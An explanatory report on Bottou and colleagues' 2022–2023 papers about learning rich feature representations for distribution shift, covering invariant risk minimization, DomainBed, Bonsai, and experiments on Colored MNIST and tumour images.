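# Léon Bottou's work on rich representations for distribution shift, 2022–2023

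## Distribution shift, invariance penalties and the papers by Bottou and his co-authors

In 2022 and 2023 Léon Bottou, a research scientist at Meta, and several co-authors published three papers on a familiar weakness of neural networks, which often do well on data like their training data but badly on other data. They proposed that a network should learn more features than its training task needs, since some of the extra features may become useful when the data change. Bottou and three colleagues had already tried to solve the same problem in 2019 with a method called invariant risk minimization. Its theory was appealing, but it did poorly in a large comparison, and the later papers start from that disappointing result.

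### Distribution shift and the terms for it

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, illustrate it with cows and camels. Suppose that most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert. A network can label nearly all of these pictures correctly by checking whether the ground is green or beige, but it then fails on a cow on a sandy beach. New pasture pictures from the same collection are in-distribution, meaning that they come from the same distribution as the training data, while the beach picture is out-of-distribution.

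One can think of such a network as two parts. Most of it turns the image into a list of numbers, called features, and a simple last layer adds these up with weights to produce a prediction. One feature might track how green the picture is, and another might track whether horns are present. The representation is the whole set of features. If $\Phi(x)$ is the list of features for input $x$ and $\mathbf{w}$ is the list of weights, the output is $\mathbf{w}^\top\Phi(x)$.

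Developers often reuse a representation on a second task, commonly by linear probing or fine-tuning. In linear probing, they freeze the features and train only a new linear last layer. In fine-tuning, they continue training the network's weights on the new task, so the features change too.

Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimization (ERM), pools all the training data and adjusts the weights to minimize the average error. If the pictures came from two countries, pooling discards which country each picture came from. That information is useful if, say, 80% of the cows in one country but 90% in the other stood on green pasture, because the difference suggests that greenness doesn't make something a cow. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore keep the data separated into environments, which are datasets for the same task collected under different conditions. A feature is spurious if its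 relation to the label changes between environments, as greenness does here.

The goal can now be put in a formula. Write $R^e(f)$ for the risk, or expected error, of a predictor $f$ in environment $e$. The quantity to make small is the worst risk over all environments that might occur, including those with no training data:

$$R^{\text{OOD}}(f)=\max_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}}R^e(f).$$

ERM controls only the average error over the training environments, and a small example from the 2019 paper shows how badly the resulting rule can fail in a new one. A cause $X_1$ is random with variance $\sigma^2$. The target $Y$ equals $X_1$ plus noise, also of variance $\sigma^2$, and a consequence $X_2$ equals $Y$ plus noise of variance 1. The task is to predict $Y$ from $X_1$ and $X_2$, given two training environments with $\sigma^2=10$ and $\sigma^2=20$. Within an environment, least squares on both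 inputs gives $X_1$ the weight $1/(\sigma^2+1)$ and $X_2$ the weight $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$. Pooling equal amounts of data from the two environments gives weights of about 0.06 and 0.94, so the prediction depends almost entirely on the consequence. It is accurate until something interferes with $X_2$. If a new environment fixes $X_2$ at a million, the prediction is off by about 940,000. The rule $Y\approx X_1$ is less accurate in training, but its weight is 1 in both environments, and changes to $X_2$ don't affect its predictions.

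### Invariant risk minimization

In 2019, Arjovsky and colleagues looked for rules of that second kind by seeking a representation for which the same last layer is the best possible in every environment. For the usual measures of error, the best last layer computes the expected label given the features. A single last layer can therefore be best everywhere only if the expected label for each value of the features is the same in every environment, which is presumably true of horns but not of greenness.

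Taken literally, the condition is very hard to optimize, because checking it for any candidate representation means solving a separate training problem in each environment. The practical version, IRMv1, replaces the condition with an invariance penalty, a term added to the training objective to favour predictors that work in the same way in every environment:

$$\min_{\Phi}\sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}}\Big[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w|w=1.0}\,R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2\Big].$$

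- $\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}$ is the set of training environments, and $e$ is one of them.
- $\Phi$ now stands for the entire network, from input to prediction.
- $R^e(\Phi)$ is the network's error in environment $e$. With this term alone the formula is ERM.
- $w$ is a dummy last layer: a single number, fixed at 1, that multiplies the network's output.
- $\nabla_{w|w=1.0}$ is the derivative of the error with respect to that number, taken at 1. If it differs from zero, scaling the output slightly up or down would reduce the error in that environment, so 1 is not the best last layer there.
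- $\|\cdot\|^2$ is the squared length, which makes every such deviation count as a cost.
- $\lambda$, zero or larger, sets the weight of the penalty against the error.

In the example with $X_1$ and $X_2$ one can work the penalty out by hand. For a predictor $aX_1+bX_2$ and squared error, the derivative vanishes when

$$\sigma^2\,(a^2+2ab+2b^2-a-2b)+b^2=0.$$

This has to hold for both $\sigma^2=10$ and $\sigma^2=20$. Subtracting one equation from the other shows that the bracket must be zero, so $b=0$, which leaves $a=0$ or $a=1$. The stable rule is $a=1$. With $a=0$, the prediction is zero for every input, which is perfectly invariant but useless, and only the error term in the formula rules it out.

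The 2019 paper proves that invariance across the training environments extends to all environments, but only for linear representations and with a number of training environments that grows with the size of the problem. Fewer environments are needed when the representation has higher rank, meaning that it destroys less information, which in hindsight points towards the later papers. Arjovsky and colleagues could not prove a comparable result for non-linear networks. They also noted briefly that the penalty is non-convex, so training can reach different solutions depending on where it starts. This problem is the main subject of the 2022 paper.

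The evidence for the penalty came from an artificial task, Colored MNIST. A network has to tell handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, with a quarter of the labels flipped at random, so that no rule based on shape can exceed 75% accuracy. Each digit is red or green. The colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% at test time. ERM reached 87.4% accuracy in training but 17.1% on the test, far below chance, because it had relied on colour. IRMv1 reached 70.8% in training and 66.9% on the test. A network given only grey images reached 73.0% on the test, so the penalty had recovered most of the accuracy that ERM lost by relying on colour.

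### The DomainBed comparison

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of the method's four inventors, then gave it a harder test in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2021). They built DomainBed, a public test bed with seven image datasets, each divided into several environments. PACS, for instance, has photographs, art, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. They held out one environment at a time, trained on the rest, and ran fourteen algorithms under identical conditions. They tried twenty random settings for each algorithm and test environment and repeated the whole study three times, training 58,000 models in all.

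Earlier papers had often passed over the difficulty of choosing settings such as $\lambda$ when, by assumption, there are no data from the test environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three ways to choose them. The first picks the setting that does best on held-out data from the training environments. The second leaves out each training environment in turn. The third uses data from the test environment, which they regard as a diagnostic rather than a fair method. The table gives accuracies in percent for ERM, invariant risk minimization (IRM) and CORAL, an older penalty that matches the mean and covariance of the features across environments.

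| Settings chosen on | ERM, all datasets | IRM, all datasets | CORAL, all datasets | ERM, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training environments, held-out data | 66.6 | 65.4 | 67.5 | 51.5 | 52.0 |
| Training environments, one left out | 63.2 | 62.0 | 65.0 | 36.7 | 40.3 |
| Test environment | 68.7 | 66.9 | 69.2 | 57.8 | 67.7 |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that no algorithm beat carefully tuned ERM by more than one point. The middle row is an exception, where CORAL leads by 1.8 points, but they found no statistically significant improvement over ERM. IRM averaged slightly below ERM under all three rules.

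The Colored MNIST columns are more revealing than the averages. IRM beats ERM by almost ten points when settings are chosen on the test environment, but the advantage shrinks to half a point when they are chosen on held-out training data. The penalty can evidently work, but only with prior knowledge of the test environment. Each environment takes a turn as the test here, so these figures are not comparable with those of 2019.

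Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz cautioned that a negative result holds only for one experimental setting, and they doubted whether anyone should expect a network to recognize cartoons after seeing only photographs. They also found that replacing a small pre-trained network with a larger one raised ERM's accuracy by 3.7 points, several times the gain of any special objective over ERM when they chose settings using held-out training data. They suspected that the quality of the pre-trained network mattered most.

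Some of this is now out of date. The benchmark study *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) still credits DomainBed with showing that earlier gains came largely from inconsistent evaluation. But newer methods do beat ERM. On PACS, *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) lists ERM at 83.8%, IRM at 81.1% and a newer method, SAGM, at 86.4%. *High-Rate Mixout* (2025) reports that averaging either the predictions or the weights of several trained models also generally outperforms ERM, though this requires training all those models.

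Other recent work supports the suspicion about pre-training. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) split the DomainBed images according to how well pre-training had captured them. Recent methods excelled on the well-captured images, but every method struggled on the rest. In *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026), a new causal training objective beats its competitors on three datasets when the pre-trained features stay frozen. With full fine-tuning, the new objective, ERM and IRM score 95.0%, 95.1% and 95.2% on the one PACS split tested. On this single, easy split, the choice of objective made no visible difference once the features could change.

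### The three papers and their shared thesis

Bottou wrote all three papers with Jianyu Zhang of New York University. David Lopez-Paz, of Meta's research laboratory in Paris, co-wrote two of them. Alexandre Ramé (Meta and Sorbonne University), Kartik Ahuja (Meta) and Matthieu Cord (Sorbonne University and the company laboratory Valeo.ai) also worked on the third. All three papers appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning.

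- Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2022), in *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma*, train repeatedly on reweighted data, merge the features found in each round, and start the invariance methods from the result; they call the algorithm Bonsai.
- Zhang and Bottou (2023), in *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions*, get a similar effect more cheaply by joining the features of several networks that differ only in their random seed.
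- Ramé, Ahuja and colleagues (2023), in *Model Ratatouille*, fine-tune copies of one pre-trained network on different auxiliary tasks, fine-tune each copy again on the target task, and average the weights.

In each of these papers, Bottou and his co-authors favor rich representations, which keep features that add nothing on the training data but may help on other data. Zhang and Bottou argue most directly that when tasks or distributions change, representations work better if they are richer than those a single training run produces. They argue that a single run tends not to keep features that do not improve its training performance.

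The goal is still robustness, as in 2019, but the order of work is different. IRMv1 has to find good features and reject spurious ones in the same run, under one objective. In the cow example, it penalizes reliance on greenness but does not help the network learn to detect horns. If the network has no horn feature yet, the penalty cannot steer it towards anything better, and a useless constant prediction is always easy to reach. Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou describe the penalties of this family as "either too strong to optimize reliably or too weak to achieve their goals". They propose collecting greenness, horns and whatever other features can be found first, and choosing among them afterwards.

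Bottou and his co-authors claim that rich features help, which is a much weaker claim than that such features make invariance penalties unnecessary. The 2022 paper keeps the penalties and presents Bonsai as a way to make them work. Most of the experiments in the two 2023 papers use no penalty, but this does not show that penalties are unnecessary. Testing that would require training with and without the penalty on the same features.

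The papers contain few claims about safety. Ramé and colleagues write that better out-of-distribution performance would allow responsible use of machine learning where robustness and safety are critical, such as in medical imaging and autonomous driving. They also hope that open collaboration on shared networks could make AI systems more responsible and reliable. Zhang and colleagues test their method on tumour images from several hospitals and report its accuracy and how much that accuracy varies between runs, but they do not analyse how errors would affect patients.

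## Theory: why one training run discards useful features

Zhang and Bottou give a short theoretical argument for why a feature that duplicates another doesn't help in training but can matter a great deal once the data change. They don't prove that training removes such features, but support that claim with earlier research into how networks learn and two experiments of their own.

### Measuring what a representation contains

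A good representation puts information about the label into a form that a simple classifier can use, so Zhang and Bottou compare the richness of representations by how well linear probing can do with them. They reject mutual information, which measures how much the features reduce uncertainty about the label, because the raw input already has the highest possible score. The pixels of a photograph contain all of the photograph's information about whether it shows a cow, but a simple last layer can do very little with them.

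Suppose that examples $(x,y)$ come from a distribution $P$, and that a loss $\ell$ measures how far a prediction is from the label. The loss has to be convex, which means that the loss of an average of two predictions is never above the average of their losses. The measure is then

$$C_P^*(\Phi)=\min_{\mathbf{w}}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(\mathbf{w}^\top\Phi(x),\,y)\big],$$

which is the expected loss of the best possible last layer on top of $\Phi$. Adding features can never raise it, because the last layer can always give the new ones a weight of zero. So $C_P^*(\Phi_1\cup\Phi_2)\le C_P^*(\Phi_2)$ for any two representations.

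If adding $\Phi_1$ makes the loss strictly lower, then $\Phi_1$ contains information not present in $\Phi_2$. Two representations carry equivalent information if neither adds anything to the other:

$$C_P^*(\Phi_1)=C_P^*(\Phi_1\cup\Phi_2)=C_P^*(\Phi_2).$$

Two representations can have the same loss and still contain different information. Suppose the label is the sum of two independent coin flips, and each representation records a different flip. They predict the label equally well alone, but together they predict it perfectly.

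### Why extra features bring no gain in training

Now imagine ideal training, which finds the features and the last layer that together minimize the expected loss, with no limit on the number or kind of features. Two runs may end with different representations, $\Phi_1$ and $\Phi_2$. Zhang and Bottou prove that the two must carry equivalent information:

1. Both runs reach the lowest loss that any representation can reach. Call it $m$.
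2. The combined list $\Phi_1\cup\Phi_2$ is also a representation, so its loss can't be below $m$.
3. Adding features never raises the loss, so it can't be above $m$ either.
4. All three losses therefore equal $m$, as the definition requires.

Averaging the two classifiers doesn't help either. Each one is a list of weights on the combined features, with zeros for the features it doesn't use, and each has loss $m$. Because the loss is convex, any average of them has a loss of at most $m$. No classifier can have a loss below $m$, so the average's loss is exactly $m$.

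Real training only comes close to this ideal. Zhang and Bottou acknowledge that averaging several networks still improves in-distribution accuracy somewhat, even when the networks differ only in their random seed. Varying the networks' data, settings or architecture improves it more, and the theorem doesn't cover that case because each network then solves a different problem.

The theorem also allows very poor representations. A single feature that equals the best possible prediction is already optimal, and it carries information equivalent to that of an optimal representation with thousands of features. Both have the same training loss, so minimizing the loss favors neither. Zhang (2025), in *AI for the Open-World*, a doctoral thesis supervised by Bottou and Yann LeCun, makes the stronger claim that ordinary training provides no incentive to build rich features "regardless of model size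 and data size". This is true when the additional data come from the same distribution, but data from new sources change the distribution, and features that were redundant before may then reduce the training loss.

### What changes on new data

Everything so far depends on the training distribution $P$. Representations that carry equivalent information under $P$ may differ greatly under another distribution. For example, suppose the label is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability and the loss is the squared error. In training, features 1 and 2 both equal the label. After the shift, feature 2 still equals the label, but feature 1 is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, independent of the label.

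| Weights on features 1 and 2 | Loss in training | Loss after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 2 |
| (½, ½) | 0 | ½ |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 |

With weights (1, 0), the prediction is wrong half the time. Each mistake is off by 2, for a squared loss of 4, so the average loss is 2. With (½, ½), the prediction is correct when the features agree and zero when they don't, so the loss is 1 half the time and averages ½. Averaging the features gave no benefit in training, but its loss is now a quarter of the loss from using feature 1 alone. It is also a sensible hedge when we don't know which feature will fail, since picking one at random gives an expected loss of 1.

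If the last layer can also be refit on labelled data from the new distribution, the best weight for feature 1 alone is zero, and the loss is 1. With both features, the best weights are (0, 1) and the loss is 0. Feature 2 now contains information not present in feature 1, although the two were equivalent in training.

A rich representation is therefore fully useful only with a way to select the right features. Labelled data from the new distribution can provide this, as in linear probing. Data from several training environments might also work if feature 1 already fails in one of them, which is the kind of evidence an invariance penalty is meant to use.

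The theory also doesn't promise that a discarded feature will help on any particular new distribution. If feature 2 also turned into a coin flip, refitting on both features would give a loss of 1, no better than feature 1 alone. Extra features can't make the best possible last layer worse, but a last layer fitted to only a few examples may put weight on irrelevant ones. Zhang and Bottou argue for keeping all the features because nobody knows in advance which ones will be useful on the new data.

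### How training loses features

In an explanation they call oversimplified, Zhang and Bottou say that training explores features more or less at random and that a feature tends to last only if it adds something to those already present. In the example, feature 2 adds nothing once the network relies on feature 1. In *Finetuning with Very-large Dropout* (2024), Zhang and Bottou call a feature strongly relevant if it reduces the training error even when all the others are available, and weakly relevant if it helps only when some of the others are missing. The training data alone is enough to find weakly relevant features, and the hope is that some will be useful after a shift.

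Part of the evidence for this explanation is that ordinary training tends to end with few active features, a tendency called sparsity bias. *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* (Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues, 2022) examines this bias in stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, which adjusts weights step by step using random batches of data. When the steps are large, the weights can jump back and forth across a valley in the loss, and the loss stops falling for a while. During this phase, noise in the updates pushes the network towards sparse features, although the objective includes no term for sparsity. The longer the steps stayed large, the sparser the representation became. The theoretical support comes from simple network models.

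Another process is gradient starvation. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term for cases where frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. The gradient, which determines each weight update, comes mostly from examples that the network still gets wrong or is unsure about. Once a quickly learned feature handles most examples, little gradient remains for learning other features.

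Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, demonstrated this with two classes of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, a small network used both coordinates. When they moved the points slightly so that a line could just separate the classes, the network ignored the vertical coordinate almost entirely. Longer training, weight decay and a different optimizer did not change this. They also proved that, for two linked features of unequal strength, strengthening the stronger one reduces the network's final response to the weaker one. The proof assumes two classes and a network so wide that its output is nearly linear in its weights.

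A similar effect appears in the two-feature example if feature 1 is three times the label and feature 2 equals the label. Gradient descent from zero weights ends at (0.3, 0.1), so feature 1 supplies 90% of the prediction. With features of equal strength, each would supply half. But starvation isn't always harmful. Pezeshki and colleagues point out that ignoring weaker features can prevent overfitting if the test data share the dominant one.

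Weight decay, a common penalty on the squared size of the weights, may also remove redundant features. In their 2024 paper, Zhang and Bottou explain that the penalty on the inner layers of a deep network encourages sparse representations, whereas in a linear model it favours using redundant features together. In the two-feature example, the squares of (½, ½) sum to ½ and those of (1, 0) sum to 1, so the penalty is smaller when the model uses both features.

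Very long training can have a related effect called neural collapse, in which all examples of a class end up with nearly the same features, losing most of what distinguished them. In *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) compared the layers of an image network on four other datasets. More collapsed layers did worse in linear probing on new classes (a correlation of −0.60) but were better at flagging unfamiliar images (0.77). The layers all belong to one network, so other differences between early and late layers may partly explain these correlations.

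### The weight-decay test

Zhang and Bottou tested the effect of weight decay on CIFAR10 and CIFAR100, two sets of small images with 10 and 100 classes. They trained a network on one set, with or without weight decay, and then used linear probing on the other. The table gives accuracies in percent.

| Trained on | Tested on | Without weight decay | With weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | CIFAR10 | 91.4 | 94.9 |
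| CIFAR10 | CIFAR100 | 49.7 | 29.2 |
| CIFAR100 | CIFAR100 | 70.4 | 76.8 |
| CIFAR100 | CIFAR10 | 78.9 | 75.9 |

Weight decay helped on the original task but hurt transfer in both directions, by more than 20 points from CIFAR10 and by only 3 from CIFAR100. One plausible reason for the difference is that telling 100 classes apart already requires most of the features needed for 10. The experiment compares only one strength of weight decay with none, and the paper lists that strength as 0.0005 beside the results but 0.00004 in the appendix.

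The result does not hold everywhere. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) trained language models of up to 4 billion parameters with different amounts of weight decay, then fine-tuned them on twelve tasks. Models trained with more weight decay than the usual 0.1 did better after fine-tuning. On reasoning tasks, the best value was 1.0 for models trained on 20 tokens (pieces of text) per parameter and 0.3 for a model trained on 140. Linear probes for a text's sentiment and topic also tended to improve with more weight decay.

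Han and colleagues agree with Zhang and Bottou that the best model on the training distribution need not be the best one to build on. One of their models had a slightly worse loss before fine-tuning when trained with weight decay of 0.3 rather than 0.1 (2.621 against 2.609), but it performed noticeably better afterwards. They disagree about whether more weight decay helps or hurts. This may be because the CIFAR networks were trained for 200 passes over a small dataset, whereas language models often make only one pass over their data. In any case, weight decay is not a reliable way to control how rich a representation is.

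### Few-shot tasks and snapshots of one run

In the other test, Zhang and Bottou checked whether a single run finds useful features and later drops them. They used few-shot tasks, in which a classifier must tell five new classes apart after seeing one or five labelled examples of each. They trained a network on other classes from the same dataset, either bird species (CUB) or everyday objects and animals (MiniImageNet). They then froze its features, fitted a small classifier for each task and averaged the accuracy over 600 tasks.

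Zhang and Bottou compared a single network with CAT5, the concatenated features of five networks that differ only in their random seed. They also concatenated the features of five snapshots saved at regular intervals during one long run. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of a classifier that compares the directions of feature vectors.

| Features | CUB, 1 example | CUB, 5 examples | MiniImageNet, 1 example | MiniImageNet, 5 examples |
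|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 69.2 | 84.4 | 57.5 | 76.5 |
| Five separate runs, joined | 76.2 | 88.9 | 63.6 | 81.2 |
| Best single snapshot | 65.6 | 81.8 | 55.7 | 75.5 |
| Five snapshots, joined | 73.7 | 87.3 | 62.9 | 81.1 |

The joined snapshots did nearly as well as the five separate runs, and with an ordinary linear classifier they did better on the one-example tasks (72.6% against 67.0% on CUB). On the hardest bird task, joining the snapshots added 8 points over the best single snapshot. It should have added little if the network accumulated features, because the last snapshot would then contain whatever the earlier ones had. Zhang and Bottou conclude that training discovers diverse features and then discards them.

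A single network seems to have enough room for the features that one training run discards. Zhang and Bottou also used distillation, training one network of the original size to reproduce the outputs of the five snapshots. That network reached 75.2% on the same bird task, slightly more than the joined snapshots.

The evidence is still indirect. The snapshot run used a different optimizer from the separate runs and lasted longer than any one of them. It also used a large step size, which may itself make features appear and disappear. Joining several noisy versions of the same feature could also improve accuracy with only one example per class, even if no feature had disappeared.

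Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) examined individual features more directly in *Features have life history. And we should care*. They used a separate tool to break the internal activity of two small language models into features at seven checkpoints in training, then matched features between checkpoints by when they were active. Many features appeared and vanished, at a rate about 40 times higher in the first 1% of training than afterwards. In the smaller model, 43% of the features with the most varied activity at the end of that early phase survived to the end of training, compared with 0.6% of those with the least varied activity. This supports the idea that networks find features and then drop them, although most of the turnover came far earlier in training than Zhang and Bottou's snapshots. Stecher and colleagues did not test whether the lost features would have helped on other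 data.

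## Tests with several training environments: coloured digits and tumour images

A feature that one training run would discard can help later only if something selects it. With several training environments, an invariance penalty might do that. Zhang and colleagues tested this on the coloured digits from 2019 and on real images of tumour tissue. The penalty was essential on the digits but made almost no difference on the tumour images.

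### Why the penalties fail on Colored MNIST

In Colored MNIST, shape matches the label 75% of the time in every environment. Colour matches it 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test environment. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, reduced the task to two bits, one for shape and one for colour, and worked out that ideal ERM always follows colour, so it is wrong 90% of the time on the test.

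Penalty methods are supposed to prevent this, but most of their inventors recommend some ordinary ERM training before switching the penalty on. Zhang and colleagues tested nine published methods with six lengths of this pre-training, from 0 to 250 passes over the data, and five penalty weights. Without pre-training, every method failed at every weight. Pre-training helped, but its effect was erratic, and too much of it could lower accuracy by more than 20 points. Even with the best length, the methods fell short of the 72.1% reached by an oracle, a network trained on digits with the colour removed.

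A new network's outputs are all close to zero, where several of the penalties are also close to zero, so a heavily weighted penalty can keep the network near its starting point. Chen, Huang and colleagues later proved a version of this for a small convolutional network in *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2023). With a heavy IRMv1 penalty and small random starting weights, the network learns neither the stable feature nor the spurious one. They also proved, for a simplified linear case, that IRMv1 strengthens the stable feature if ERM has already learned it well, but weakens it further if ERM has barely learned it. The length of pre-training should therefore matter a lot.

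Zhang and colleagues then started from the correct solution instead. They obtained it by training a network without colour, then continued training with six of the methods at their largest penalty weights. The networks drifted away from the solution and towards relying on colour. The penalties are therefore strong enough to obstruct training but don't keep a good solution in place, a combination Zhang and colleagues call the optimization-generalization dilemma.

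The drift has two possible causes. The penalty may be too weak against the pull of the training error, or a wrong solution may satisfy it. For IRMv1 with squared error, one can check the second possibility by hand in the two-bit version. Let $a$ be the output when shape and colour both indicate $+1$, and $b$ the output when shape indicates $+1$ but colour indicates $-1$. Reversing both bits reverses the sign of the output. If shape is wrong in a fraction $\alpha$ of examples, the penalty can vanish in both training environments only when

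$$a=b\qquad\text{or}\qquad a+b=\frac{1}{1-2\alpha}.$$

When $a=b$, the predictor ignores colour. On Colored MNIST, $\alpha$ is 0.25 and the full equations have no real solution in the other case. But Kamath and colleagues also studied environments where shape is wrong 10% of the time and colour 20% or 25%. There the other case has a solution with $a\approx0.96$ and $b\approx0.29$, which satisfies the penalty while still using colour. When the colours reverse, this predictor has a loss of 0.38, worse than ERM's 0.28.

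So for IRMv1 on the standard task, a weak penalty looks like the better explanation. But the calculation assumes unlimited data, and Kamath and colleagues found invariant risk minimization very fragile on finite samples.

### How Bonsai builds a representation

Bonsai finds the features before any penalty comes in:

1. Train a network with ERM, stopping before it overfits.
2. Split the training examples into those the network classifies correctly and those it gets wrong.
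3. Train a second network from scratch to minimize the average loss of whichever group is doing worse.
4. For each further round, split the examples again with the newest network, add the two new groups to the list, and train another network on the worst group's loss.
5. Merge the results by distillation. One new network gets a shared representation and a separate linear last layer for each earlier network, and it learns to reproduce all their outputs.

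Step 3 can be written as

$$\min_{\Phi,\mathbf{w}}\;\max_i\;C_i(\Phi,\mathbf{w}),$$

where $C_i$ is the average loss on group $i$. Suppose the best last layer on the old features can't bring the worst group's loss below some value. If the new network gets below it, the new network must have found useful information that the old features lacked.

In Colored MNIST, colour matches the label in 85% of the pooled training examples. Suppose the first network predicts the label from colour alone. Colour then matches the label in every example it gets right and in none of the examples it gets wrong. If both groups count equally, colour matches the label exactly half the time and doesn't help predict it. Shape still matches the label 75% of the time in each group, so the second network has to learn shape. The merged representation contains both features.

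Bonsai does not require labels showing which environment each example came from. It searches for features that the previous networks missed, and later training selects among them.

### Results on the digits

Zhang and colleagues compared four starting points for six penalty methods and ERM. The table gives test accuracies in percent.

| Method | Random start | After ERM | Bonsai, trainable | Bonsai, frozen |
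|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | 54.0 | 68.9 | 66.5 | 69.9 |
| vREx | 53.1 | 69.3 | 70.3 | 69.9 |
| SD | 49.8 | 65.5 | 69.8 | 70.4 |
| IGA | 51.8 | 50.7 | 69.4 | 70.0 |
| Fishr | 53.9 | 69.2 | 70.2 | 69.4 |
| CLOvE | 43.9 | 63.7 | 67.1 | 68.4 |
| ERM | 27.3 | 27.3 | 43.4 | 35.6 |

With frozen Bonsai features, all six penalty methods come within four points of the oracle. ERM reaches only 35.6% on the same features. The features include shape, but colour predicts the training labels better, so a last layer trained with ERM still relies on colour.

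However, the extra term does not have to compare environments. Spectral decoupling (SD) penalizes large outputs and treats the data as a single training set, yet it has the highest score in the last column. ERM lacks anything here that discourages reliance on colour, and an invariance penalty is only one way to add this.

Bonsai's advantage over well-chosen ERM pre-training is small for IRMv1, vREx and Fishr (one point or less with frozen features) but much larger for IGA. Zhang and colleagues chose the penalty weights, pre-training lengths and stopping points by looking at test accuracy, which nobody could do in a real application. They argue that this favours ERM pre-training, since its results depend heavily on the pre-training length. Bonsai's main benefit for the three stronger methods may be that it needs less tuning.

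A method can also do well on Colored MNIST with the cruder strategy of finding the easiest feature and then using the second easiest. Zhang and colleagues therefore built an inverse version in which shape predicts the training labels better than colour does. PI, which aims for the second-easiest feature, fell from 70.9% on the original task to 51.0% on the inverse one. ERM on frozen Bonsai features rose to 71.7%, and the penalty methods on those features scored between 71.9% and 84.0%. Most of the penalties still helped considerably, even though the right feature was now the easiest to learn.

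### Tumour images from five hospitals

Camelyon17, a more realistic test, consists of small image patches of lymph-node tissue. The network has to tell whether the centre of each patch contains a tumour. The patches come from five hospitals whose equipment and procedures may differ. The standard version belongs to WILDS, a collection of datasets with real distribution shifts. Its training set has 302,436 patches from three hospitals, and its test set has 85,054 from a fourth. Patches from the fifth hospital are available for choosing settings.

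Zhang and colleagues ran ERM and several penalty methods on Bonsai features. One of these methods, vREx, penalizes differences in error between environments. Zhang and Bottou later added the joined features of *n* separately trained networks (CAT*n*) and a distilled version of the same networks. All settings were chosen on held-out images from the training hospitals. The table gives test accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation over five runs.

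| Features | ERM | vREx |
|---|---|---|
| One ERM network (frozen for vREx) | 66.6 ± 9.8 | 69.6 ± 10.5 |
| Bonsai, two rounds, trainable | 72.8 ± 3.2 | 73.4 ± 3.3 |
| Bonsai, two rounds, frozen | 78.2 ± 2.6 | 77.9 ± 2.7 |
| Bonsai, three rounds, frozen | 72.9 ± 5.3 | 72.7 ± 5.4 |
| CAT2 | 74.3 ± 8.0 | 74.3 ± 8.0 |
| CAT5 | 75.0 ± 2.7 | 75.2 ± 2.9 |
| CAT20 | 76.5 ± 0.5 | 76.4 ± 0.5 |
| Twenty networks, distilled | 73.2 ± 2.3 | 73.3 ± 2.5 |

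Frozen two-round Bonsai features raise ERM's average by almost 12 points and cut the variation between runs by about three quarters. The benefit comes from combining features. The first-round network alone scores 66.6% and the second-round network alone scores 73.2%, compared with 78.2% for the merged features.

More rounds don't necessarily help. The third-round network reaches only 61.8%, and distillation must then fit its weaker features into a representation of the same size. Distillation is also sensitive to weight decay. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 0.000001 to 0.01 during the merging step, ERM's accuracy on the frozen features fell to 75.2% and its standard deviation tripled.

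CAT20 comes close to Bonsai and its results vary least, but it requires training twenty networks and keeping all their features. Distilling them into one network loses about three points. Zhang and Bottou conclude that changing the seed is a fairly weak way to get diverse features and that better methods are worth looking for.

The penalty adds almost nothing in any row where both methods use the same features. When Zhang and colleagues chose settings on the spare hospital instead, vREx scored 79.5% and ERM 78.6% on frozen Bonsai features, a difference well within the variation between runs.

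The difference from Colored MNIST probably comes from how well the competing features predict the training labels. In the digits, colour predicts the label better than shape does in both training environments, so ERM relies on colour whenever possible. Nobody has identified such a feature in Camelyon17. Ordinary networks already do very well on new images from the training hospitals. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) reports 96.6% for the same type of network. If several features each predict the label nearly perfectly, ERM can spread its weight across them, which helps when one of them fails in a new hospital.

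A penalty such as vREx would also have little effect, because errors close to zero in every hospital can't differ much. The digits have noisy labels, so the errors stay large and still reflect the change in colour's reliability. This explanation fits the results, but Zhang and colleagues did not test it. They were surprised that Bonsai helped ERM as much as it helped the penalty methods.

In *AI for the Open-World*, Zhang concludes that rich features, not invariance penalties, are what matters in this field. This is a fair reading of the Camelyon17 results, but it doesn't fit Colored MNIST, where ERM reached only about half the accuracy of the penalty methods on the same frozen features.

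### Whether ERM features already suffice

In *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022) suspected instead that ERM already learns good enough features and that the difficulty is finding the right last layer.

To test this, they trained networks with ERM on DomainBed datasets, froze the features and fitted a new last layer using labelled examples from both the training and test environments. They call this "cheating", since test-environment labels are not supposed to be available. The new last layer beat the best existing methods by 10 to 15 points and usually did about as well as a whole network trained with access to the same labels. Features from before the ERM training did not reliably do well with this procedure, so the large number of features alone can't explain the result.

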